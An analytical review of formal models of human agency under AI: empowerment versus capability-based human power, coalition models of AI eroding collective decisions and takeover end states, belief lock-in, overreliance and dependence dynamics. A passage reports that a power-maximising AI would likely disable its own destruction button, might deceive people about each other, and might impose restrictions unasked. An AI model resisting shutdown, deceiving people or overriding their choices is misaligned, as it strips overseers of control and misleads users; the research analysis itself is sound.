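In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions could influence what happens next. If $A$ now stands for the person's actions over a chosen number of steps and $S'$ for the state that results, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[H(S') - H(S'\mid A)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, $p(a)$, not just the person's usual one.

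If the analyst's four buttons work, pressing each equally often creates 2 bits of uncertainty about the result, and knowing which button she pressed removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant disables two buttons, 1 bit remains. If the assistant ignores the buttons but settles each claim as she would wish, knowing which button she pressed doesn't help predict the result, and her empowerment is 0. The buttons would still appear to work in a log of her work, because she would press the button for the result she wanted and get that result every time. Someone would have to press the buttons at random to discover that they do nothing.

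Empowerment does not depend on whether the outcomes matter to anybody. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme example. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One AI system blocks all the goals but lets the person flip any one of seven useless switches, or none, at each step. That makes $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. Another system freezes the switches but lets the person reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all. That makes $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore keep the switches working and block every goal.

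Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, while Klyubin's original version counts only final states. Counting only final states doesn't fix the problem in this case, because three steps can produce 64 final arrangements of the switches (6 bits), compared with five final states in the other system (2.32 bits).

### Reaching goals a person might have

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by what a person could achieve. They represent a goal $g$ as a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's *capability* for that goal is 1 if the world is already in such a state. Otherwise it is

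$$C(s,g) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state if the person pursues $g$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that goals count for less the longer they take. If the process ends without success, the capability is 0. Individual human power then combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1 .$$

The AI system needs a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal the person has.

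Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for $I$ from seven axioms, which determine its shape step by step:

| Requirements | What they imply |
|---|---|
| All goals count alike; more capability for any goal means more power; goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which ranks higher; unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum, with one term for each goal |
| Shifting capability from a harder goal to an easier one increases power | Each term grows faster as capability rises |
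| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher | Each term is a power of capability, $C^\zeta$ |
| Powers in two unrelated areas of life add up | The formula takes the logarithm of the sum |

The axioms don't fix the value of $\zeta$, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Their axioms for capability also allow other formulas, and they chose this one partly for simplicity. If a person can reach $k$ goals with certainty, their power is $\log_2 k$ for any $\zeta$, so four working buttons again give 2 bits. But if each of four goals has only a 50% chance of success, power is 0 bits with $\zeta = 2$, whereas it would be 1 bit if $\zeta$ could be 1.

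The preference for reliable goals is disputable. With $\zeta = 2$, a person with a 60% chance of one goal and a 40% chance of another gains power if the chances change to 70% and 30%. She might well call that a loss if she cares most about the less likely goal, but the requirement that all goals count alike rules out this objection.

### Where empowerment and human power disagree

The table compares the two measures in simple situations. Each outcome counts as a possible goal, $\zeta$ is 2, and delays are ignored. The "fallible chooser" is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any given alternative.

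| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Human power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four working buttons | 2 | 2 |
| Two working buttons | 1 | 1 |
| Four buttons that each work 75% of the time, with a random other result otherwise | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| The same result whatever the person does | 0 | 0 |
| One of four results at random, whatever the person does | 0 | −2 |
| 19 options, fallible chooser | 4.25 | 2.40 |
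| 100 options, fallible chooser | 6.64 | 1.50 |

Two reliable buttons score higher than four unreliable ones on empowerment but lower on human power. If the exponent $\zeta$ were above 2.41, the two reliable buttons would score higher on both measures.

In two of the rows, the person has no influence at all. Empowerment is 0 in both, but human power is lower when the result is random. Heitzig and Potham suggest that in this case "nature" has the power that the person lacks. (Their full theory also counts the present state as a goal already attained, so that nobody's power is negative.)

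Adding options always increases empowerment in these examples, but human power falls once a menu becomes confusing. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $e^{\beta}$ is how many times more likely a person is to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. With $\zeta = 2$, the best number for the fallible chooser is 19, but she then picks the option she wants only 53% of the time. Almost anyone would choose wrongly about half the time from the menu this formula recommends for them, and many people would consider such a menu too long.

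If an assistant reads her wishes and acts on them, her empowerment is 0 because her actions change nothing, but the formula for human power would give 2 bits because she would get whichever of the four results she wanted. Heitzig and Potham's theory excludes this case because its AI system doesn't know people's goals. In their setting, an assistant that ignores her actions can only produce one fixed result, so her power is 0 even if that result is the one she wants.

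Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the two measures are linked in one direction. If a person reliably reaches whatever goal they pursue, an observer who sees only the results can tell which goal it was. This information can reach the results only through the person's actions, so those actions must be capable of carrying it:

$$\text{minimum implied by human power} \;\leq\; \text{information about the goal in the results} \;\leq\; \mathfrak{E}.$$

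For $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which the person can achieve together, the minimum is

$$\log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I}}{N},$$

where $h(e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $e$. (If $e$ is above the error rate of a random guess, the minimum is zero.) For the four unreliable buttons, $e = 0.44$, so human power of 1.17 bits guarantees at least 0.32 bits of empowerment. The actual value is 0.79. There is no such guarantee in the other direction. The person with seven useless switches has 9 bits of empowerment, but all their capabilities are zero.

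In another example, each of two buttons produces the result on its label 90% of the time and otherwise nothing useful. If someone swaps the wires, each button produces the other's result. The information about the goal stays at 0.9 bits and empowerment doesn't change, but the person's capability for both goals falls from 0.9 to 0 if they keep pressing the same buttons. If they noticed the swap, they could press the other button and get their capability back, so human power depends partly on what the modeller thinks people know.

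Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five goals. Empowerment and the minimum implied by human power ranked pairs of situations the same way about four times out of five. This was a favourable test, because every outcome was a possible goal and no buttons were swapped. They disclose that the AI model Claude did the derivations and drafted the text, but the examples with switches and buttons are small enough to check by hand.

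Measuring human power requires a list of possible goals, and the list can distort the score. If it divides "have a hot drink" into ten kinds of tea, the score of anyone who can get tea rises by up to 3.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that someone could manipulate the list this way, and they consider a version that avoids choosing goals by counting every possible state as one. That version has the same problem as empowerment, because if each final arrangement of the seven switches counts as a goal, the useless switches again score higher than the system that provides what people want.

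People can also have a high score without controlling the AI system. Heitzig and Potham find that a system designed to increase human power would usually let people pause it, but would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. They say the system might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. Being deceived lowers a person's score only if it makes some goal harder to reach.

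### A share in collective decisions

Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores into one for a whole population, with a parameter $\xi$ that protects the least powerful:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$. With $\xi = 2$ and everyone starting at 1 bit, no gain for three other people can compensate for one person's loss of their last bit. This treats power as something that individuals have. Many important decisions instead depend on which people agree with each other, as in a court, a board or a parliament.

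*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, models such decisions with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decision-making. A *decisive coalition* is a set of members who can determine the result if they agree. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The study proposes three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

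In a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are 10 ways to choose them. If AI systems take over some of the seats, the coalitions change as follows:

| Seats held by AI systems | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

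With two AI members, humans still hold a majority of seats, but they can win without an AI vote only if all three agree. With three AI members, humans always need at least one AI vote to win. The first AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, so most of the change happens when humans still hold four of the five seats.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways for AI to erode human agency, and the committee shows why they need more than one metric:

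- *AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power. In the table, it changes who belongs to the minimal coalitions, but their size stays at three.
- *Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer humans take part. If the committee shrinks to three people and no AI system joins, every coalition is still all-human, but two people are now enough to decide.
- *AI agenda control* means that AI systems shape which alternatives reach the human decision-makers. If an AI system reduces 20 proposals to two before five humans vote, the vote itself still has ten all-human coalitions. To detect the change, an analyst has to treat the shortlisting as part of the decision. In terms of options, the committee's choice has shrunk from 4.3 bits to 1.

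The coalition counts in the table show which members could win together, but not how likely they are to win. The counts are the same whether or not some members tend to vote alike, although this changes how often each member wins. If all five members vote independently and at random, each is on the winning side 69% of the time. If the two AI members always vote alike and the three humans still vote independently and at random, the AI members' side wins 88% of the time and each human's side wins 63% of the time.

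In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse a loss of agency by then: the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated.

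But having a single minimal coalition is neither necessary nor sufficient for humans to have lost their say. A committee of five people that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition, the whole committee, yet people still make every decision. If AI systems hold all five seats in the majority vote, humans have no say, but there are still ten minimal coalitions. Anyone monitoring the approach to the end state therefore also has to track how many of the coalition's members are human.

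### Options that people give up on purpose

People can exercise autonomy by giving up options, as when they delegate a decision, sign a contract or ask an assistant to block gambling websites. A measure that counted every lost option as lost autonomy would give the highest score to people who never committed to anything. Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations. But he worries that many reasonable acts of delegation could add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

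It helps to ask whether people can take back decisions they have delegated. Suppose the analyst can switch off the assistant that ignores her buttons. Over one step, her empowerment is still 0. Over two steps, she can switch off the assistant and then press a button, so her empowerment is 2 bits. A short horizon therefore makes voluntary delegation look like a complete loss of influence, while a longer one counts her ability to end it.

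The off switch helps her less if she has lost the skill to decide alone. If only half her button presses now give the result she wants, her human power without the assistant is 0 bits. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of acting, including ones she no longer knows how to choose.

Neither measure records whether a person asked for a restriction. A gambler who can't open betting websites has the same options whether he requested the block or someone else imposed it. Heitzig and Potham expect a system that promotes long-term human power to withhold the means of self-harm unless it estimates that the person probably won't use them for that. It might therefore impose the block without asking, and the gambler's long-term score could rise as a result.

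Human power has an advantage over measuring how many of people's actual wants are satisfied if the AI system can change what people want. An assistant that persuades people to want only what it already provides would satisfy more of their actual wants, but it wouldn't increase human power, because the formula also counts the goals they have stopped pursuing.

### Levels and trends

A person's current level of autonomy doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Boudreaux considers the trend more important than the level, and suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles.

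A fall in how often people override an AI system can mean that the system has improved or that they are checking it less. If the system's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the override rate of a person who checks everything perfectly will also fall from 20% to 5%. A person who has stopped checking most recommendations could show the same fall with no improvement in the system. To tell these explanations apart, an organisation would have to insert deliberate errors and count how many of them people catch.

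Trends in bits can also obscure how much autonomy is left. A person who goes from four options to two loses 1 bit, as does a person who goes from 1,024 to 512, but the first has only 1 bit left while the second still has 9.

Heitzig and Potham discuss turning a trend in long-term human power into a rule for AI systems. One version forbids any decrease, and another forbids only a fall below the starting level. If power rises from 2 bits to 5 and then falls to 3, the first rule is broken but the second is not. They warn that such rules may be impossible to satisfy, and even a rule that is satisfied can preserve a bad situation. If people start with 0.5 bits, a system that keeps them there forever breaks neither rule.

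## What happens when many people rely on the same systems?

People who all consult the same AI system can end up voting alike. Suppose that 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on fewer than one question in a billion. If they all copy one AI system that is also wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong on one question in five. Each person is equally accurate in both cases, so a study of individual users' accuracy would not detect the difference.

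Neither the users nor the AI system learns in this example. Other models let the AI system learn from its users, or let users copy each other's habits, to test whether a whole population can get stuck.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI system and $N-1$ users who try to estimate the same unknown quantity $\mu$, such as the effect of a drug. In each round, each of these $N$ agents makes its own noisy measurement. Agent $i$'s private estimate $\hat\mu_i$ is the average of its own measurements. Its aggregate belief $\nu_i$ also includes what other agents have reported and is the only belief that others can see.

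Each belief has a precision, which is 1 divided by its variance and shows how certain the agent is. Bayes' rule combines independent estimates by adding their precisions and weighting each estimate by its precision. If $p_i$ is the precision of the private estimate, $q_i$ is that of the aggregate belief, and a prime marks the next round, then

$$q_i' = p_i' + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j, \qquad \nu_i' = \frac{p_i'\,\hat\mu_i' + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j\,\nu_j}{q_i'} .$$

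The number $w_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s trust in agent $j$. At 0, $i$ ignores $j$, and at 1, $i$ takes $j$'s stated certainty at face value. The AI system trusts each user to the extent $\lambda_1$, each user trusts the AI system to the extent $\lambda_2$, and users don't talk to each other. With two users, and the AI system in the first row, the trust matrix is

$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

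Each further user adds another $\lambda_1$ to the first row, another $\lambda_2$ to the first column, and zeros elsewhere.

The agents' only mistake is treating each other's reports as independent evidence. A user tells the AI system what she believes, the system includes her belief in its next report, and she counts that report as new evidence for her belief. As in Chandra and colleagues' model of a single conversation, people reason correctly but are wrong about where their evidence comes from.

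Suppose that the AI system becomes one unit more certain. Each user then adds $\lambda_2$ units of certainty, and the AI system adds $\lambda_1$ times that amount for every user. After two rounds, $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units have come back to it. Certainty therefore feeds on itself if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1 .$$

With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. With only one user, the product of the two trust values has to exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that changes slowly and differs between users. The products for all users must then add up to more than 1, so ten users with mutual trust of 0.4 would be enough, however little the other 90 trust the system.

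Above the threshold, shared certainty grows exponentially, while the precision of private evidence grows only linearly. New measurements soon have almost no effect, so the shared belief stops changing.

### How false is the false belief?

According to the theorem as printed, the *private* estimate $\hat\mu_i$ has no chance of converging to the truth above the threshold. That can't be right, because the average of a person's own unbiased measurements converges to the truth whatever anyone else believes. The proof uses the error of the aggregate belief $\nu_i$, so the theorem is presumably about that belief.

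The theorem also proves only that the frozen belief is not exactly true, but the update equations give the size of the error. With 100 users, equal trust in both directions and a product of 1.1, the frozen belief is typically wrong by about 2% of the typical error in one measurement, which makes it about as accurate as a simple average of everyone's first 25 measurements. But the group is far too certain of it. After 200 rounds, the group's stated uncertainty is less than a hundredth of its actual error. With complete trust on both sides, the first round or two almost entirely determine the frozen belief, and its error rises to between 10% and 33% of the typical error in one measurement.

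The greater danger is that the group can't correct a bad start. Suppose a rumour biases everyone's first 20 measurements in the same direction, and all later measurements are sound. If people pooled their evidence honestly, the rumour's share of their belief would fall to 10% after 200 rounds and keep falling. In the example with a product of 1.1, 61% of the rumour's bias stays in the belief permanently.

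### Evidence, checking and the size of the crowd

Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from humans could counteract lock-in, but leave open how these interact with the feedback. Part of the answer follows from their equations, in which the threshold for lock-in depends only on trust. A better source of measurements would make the belief at which an AI system freezes more accurate, but wouldn't prevent it from freezing.

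Fact-checking can work differently if it makes people discard what they learned from the AI system. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying others need not leave a population better off even if copying takes little effort. The simulated people could also learn from an AI system that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained until people could override the AI system by relearning for themselves after a copied answer failed. They could do this only because they were able to notice the failure, which chatbot users often can't do.

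The number of users matters less than the threshold suggests if trust falls as groups grow. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. Suppose the AI system gives all its users together the weight of $c$ people. Then $\lambda_1$, which stands for how strongly the system learns from its users' preferences, equals $c/(N-1)$. The condition for lock-in becomes $c\,\lambda_2 > 1$, which doesn't depend on the number of users. If the system gives all its users together the weight of one person, they would have to trust it more than themselves for lock-in to occur. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for a real chatbot.

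Two models reach related conclusions using different learning rules. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) starts from the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, and adds an AI system that learns from the population and influences it. If a single global system updates rapidly, it amplifies small errors in how its training weights different people. Above a threshold speed, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across all plausible social networks. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) also finds that strong enough feedback makes small errors grow, even if nobody is malicious or irrational. The speed of retraining therefore matters as well as trust, whereas the AI system in the lock-in model updates in every round.

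### A hundred language models and an authority

Qiu and colleagues also simulated lock-in with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. It played 100 people with opinions about a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, these simulated people updated their views after consulting an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1 nano, which drew its opinion from the group's. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

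On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have left the US Supreme Court earlier, opinions started in two camps with an average of about 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was near 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions given to the simulated people may explain some of the convergence. They described the authority as having expertise and specified how much to trust it. They also ruled out calling the topic complex and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, which makes views near the middle hard to express. A run with an authority that couldn't read the group's opinions would show how much of the convergence comes from feedback.

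The simulation also doesn't test the theorem, because the simulated people receive no new evidence and the topics have no measurable true answer. The results therefore show a loss of diversity rather than a false belief that survives evidence against it. Qiu and colleagues say that future simulations should include both an authority and new evidence.

### Changes in what people write to chatbots

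Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They removed conversations that seemed to come from automated applications, extracted about 5.4 million concepts, and arranged these in a tree with similar concepts close together. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

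They measure diversity by repeatedly drawing two concepts, $u$ and $v$, from people's messages. If $|T|$ is the size of the tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both, the score is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|} .$$

The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. But a few close pairs can dominate the average inside the logarithm. If 99% of pairs had nothing in common and 1% were the same concept twice, the score would be only 0.30. So a low score may mainly mean that people keep mentioning the same few things.

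Over the year, this score fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues included all subjects, diversity fell for both models. They suggest the rises may come from people learning to use a versatile tool in more ways. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall among heavy users. People who found the answers repetitive may have left early, which would make the remaining light users look more diverse.

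The second analysis tests whether the trend in diversity changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions learn from people whom earlier versions influenced, each switch should speed up the loss of diversity. The main measure turned downwards after all three switches with usable data. For two switches, the other measures mostly showed the same change. For the third, to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only two of the six measures fell significantly, and one rose ($p = 0.06$).

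Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users, accounting for who they were, when they wrote and what language they used. All six measures fell as the number of past version switches rose, but only two fell significantly. The fall in the main measure was not significant ($p = 0.07$).

These results fit the feedback hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. A new version may differ in tone, ability and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these can change what people ask about, whether or not the developer trained it on users' messages. People may also write about fewer subjects without agreeing more about them, and when they do agree, it may be because they have found the right answer. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They propose randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters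 a chatbot's answers.

### Three other ways to get stuck

Populations can also get stuck without converging on a belief. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) models people who stop checking AI answers because their colleagues have stopped. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* connects people's abilities to the quality of AI training data. Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* treats AI use as a contagion that displaces human contact.

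| Model | What is supposed to reinforce itself | When it tips | Parameters from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas | Unchecked use that others can see | Only in a simplified version, if peer influence is strong and the advantage of checking is moderate | None |
| *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* | Lost ability, worse data and worse AI systems | Reportedly at a critical level of offloading, but not in the printed equations | None |
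| Wang | AI support and weaker human ties | After a large enough shock, if AI use fades where ties are strong but spreads where they are weak | None |

### Colleagues who don't check

In Biswas's simulations, 400 people each face 100 tasks. For each task, they can work alone, accept the AI system's answer, or check it. People who check learn how good the answer was, while those who don't get a weaker signal that makes the system look better than it is. The AI system's quality and the network of contacts stay fixed, so only people's trust and behaviour change.

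Accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive when people see others do it. If $\pi$ is the share of a person's contacts who accepted an answer unchecked on the previous task, the payoff from not checking rises by $s\pi$, where $s$ is the strength of this social influence and a correct answer is worth 1. With a poor AI system and hard tasks, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 reduced the share of answers people checked from 29% to 0.2%. The overreliance score, which measures the harm from unchecked wrong answers, rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

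Sharing experiences didn't have this effect. It made people's levels of trust more alike, but average overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31, even when some people had many more contacts and others counted their reports more than once. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the same double counting locks in beliefs. The results probably differ because Biswas limits how certain people can become, so their own new experiences always keep some weight. Well-connected people did affect overreliance when contacts passed on opinions instead of experiences. It fell from 0.299 to 0.272 if the best-connected people started with low trust.

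A simplified version of the model can tip. The share $u$ of people who don't check then settles where

$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(su-c)}} ,$$

where $c$ is the advantage of being careful and $\theta$ is how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. Two stable outcomes are possible only if $\theta s$ is above 4, and $c$ must also lie in a limited range. With $\theta = 10$ and $s = 0.6$, that range is from 0.26 to 0.34. At $c = 0.30$, a population can settle with either 7% or 93% of people not checking.

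The full simulation doesn't do this. Populations that started with low and high trust ended up in the same state at every value of $s$, even when $\theta$ was 30. Biswas attributes the smooth change to differences between people, chance, and an advantage of checking that varies over time. Biswas expects checking to decline gradually in practice, which would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

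Biswas also compared ways to restore checking, starting from $s = 0.3$. Regret measures how much worse people's choices are than the best available ones:

| Intervention | Answers checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Let people see others checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Reduce peer influence by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make checking cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

Showing people that others check restored checking better than making checking easier did, but it was also a much stronger intervention. Seeing everyone else check raises the payoff from checking by 1.0, as much as a correct answer is worth, while making checking easier raises it by at most 0.15. Weaker versions of the visibility intervention restored checking only partly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that visibility works better when the two interventions are equally strong.

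Biswas checked that the model reproduces some known patterns, such as people losing trust after they see errors, but did not fit any of its parameters to data. An organisation could estimate $s$ by recording how often employees check answers and randomly varying whether they see their colleagues check them.

### Human ability, data and AI capability

*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* tracks human ability $H$, the quality of shared data $Q$ and the capability of AI models $M$. People hand over a fixed share $u$ of their thinking:

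$$\frac{dH}{dt} = a(1-u) - buH + r_H, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = cH - d\alpha uM + r_Q, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = eQ - f\beta\alpha uM + r_M .$$

People gain ability by thinking for themselves and lose it by offloading that thinking. Able people produce good data, which improves models, while synthetic content lowers both data quality and model capability. The $r$ terms stand for outside help, such as education, data curation and technical innovation.

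The printed equations can't produce the loss of stability that the paper reports at a critical value of $u$. With $u$ fixed, they are linear and have a single equilibrium, and the eigenvalues show that it is stable whenever $u$ is above zero. The first equation also has no term for $M$, so the quality of AI models never affects human ability, and the equations lack the loop that the paper describes.

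What the equations do predict is a smooth decline. Human ability settles at

$$H^* = \frac{a(1-u)+r_H}{bu} .$$

With $a = b$ and no outside help, data quality is 4 when people hand over 20% of their thinking ($u = 0.2$), 1 at 50%, and 0.25 at 80%. The paper places its critical value where data quality changes most sharply as $u$ rises. By its own formulas, that point is the lowest $u$ simulated, so the critical value depends on the range the modeller chooses.

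A version in which people offload more as AI models outperform them would complete the feedback loop and might have two stable states, as the models of individual delegation do. The paper describes its equations as a conceptual framework rather than a validated model of people or society, and its simulations use chosen values.

### When AI use displaces human contact

Wang adapts equations from epidemiology to people who turn to AI systems for advice and emotional support. Let $e$ be the share of a population who use AI casually, $a$ the share who depend on it, and $h = 1-e-a$ the share who rely mainly on other people. *Relational capital* $R$, from 0 to 1, measures how much good human support is available. Then

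$$\frac{de}{dt} = \big[\beta_0+\beta_1(1-R)\big](e+a)h - (\kappa+\delta)e,$$

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \kappa e - (\gamma_0+\gamma_1R)\,a, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \rho h(1-R) - \sigma(a+\theta e)R .$$

In one model, people start using AI because others do, and they start faster when human support is weak. Casual users become dependent at rate $\kappa$ or stop using AI at rate $\delta$. Dependent users recover faster when they have people to turn to. Contact between people rebuilds human support, and AI use erodes it. The parameter $\theta$ measures how much less casual use erodes support than dependence does.

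The important quantity is the average number of new users that each new user brings in. If $R$ stays fixed, it is

$$G(R) = \frac{\big[\beta_0+\beta_1(1-R)\big]\,(\gamma_0+\gamma_1R+\kappa)}{(\kappa+\delta)(\gamma_0+\gamma_1R)} .$$

In Wang's example, $G$ is 0.85 when human support is intact, so AI use that starts in a small group dies out. With no human support, $G$ is 13.4. This difference makes a second stable state possible, in which 26% of people use AI casually, 48% depend on it, and $R$ is only 0.29. A saddle lies between the two stable states, where about 22% of people use AI and $R$ is 0.83. A population can therefore recover from a small rise in AI use, but a large rise can move it into the second state, where it stays.

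The trap exists once $G(1)$ exceeds about 0.69, well before AI use can spread through a population with intact support. Reducing social pressure alone would free a trapped population only if $\beta_0$ fell from 0.247 to about 0.20. Another option is to lower $\beta_1$, which makes AI less attractive to people with little support. Wang proves that every population recovers if $G(0)$ is below 1, but lowering $\beta_1$ can't achieve that in this example, because $G(0)$ would still be 3.9 at $\beta_1 = 0$. That condition is stricter than necessary, though, and solving for the equilibria numerically shows that the trap disappears when $\beta_1$ falls from 0.60 to just below 0.50.

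Contact between groups can also start the spread. Wang models 30 linked groups, each of which would recover if isolated. When people also respond to AI use in neighbouring groups, the number of new users per user rises from 0.85 to 1.13, and a small cluster of users in one group can eventually draw all 30 into the trap.

None of these numbers comes from data. Wang motivates the model with studies such as a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use, in which people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less. Since they chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the reverse. The model includes both directions, but the trial doesn't provide the rates needed to tell whether a trap exists. Wang also cites a survey in which chatbot companions made some users more confident socially. The model can't represent this benefit, because its equations only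 allow AI use to reduce human support.
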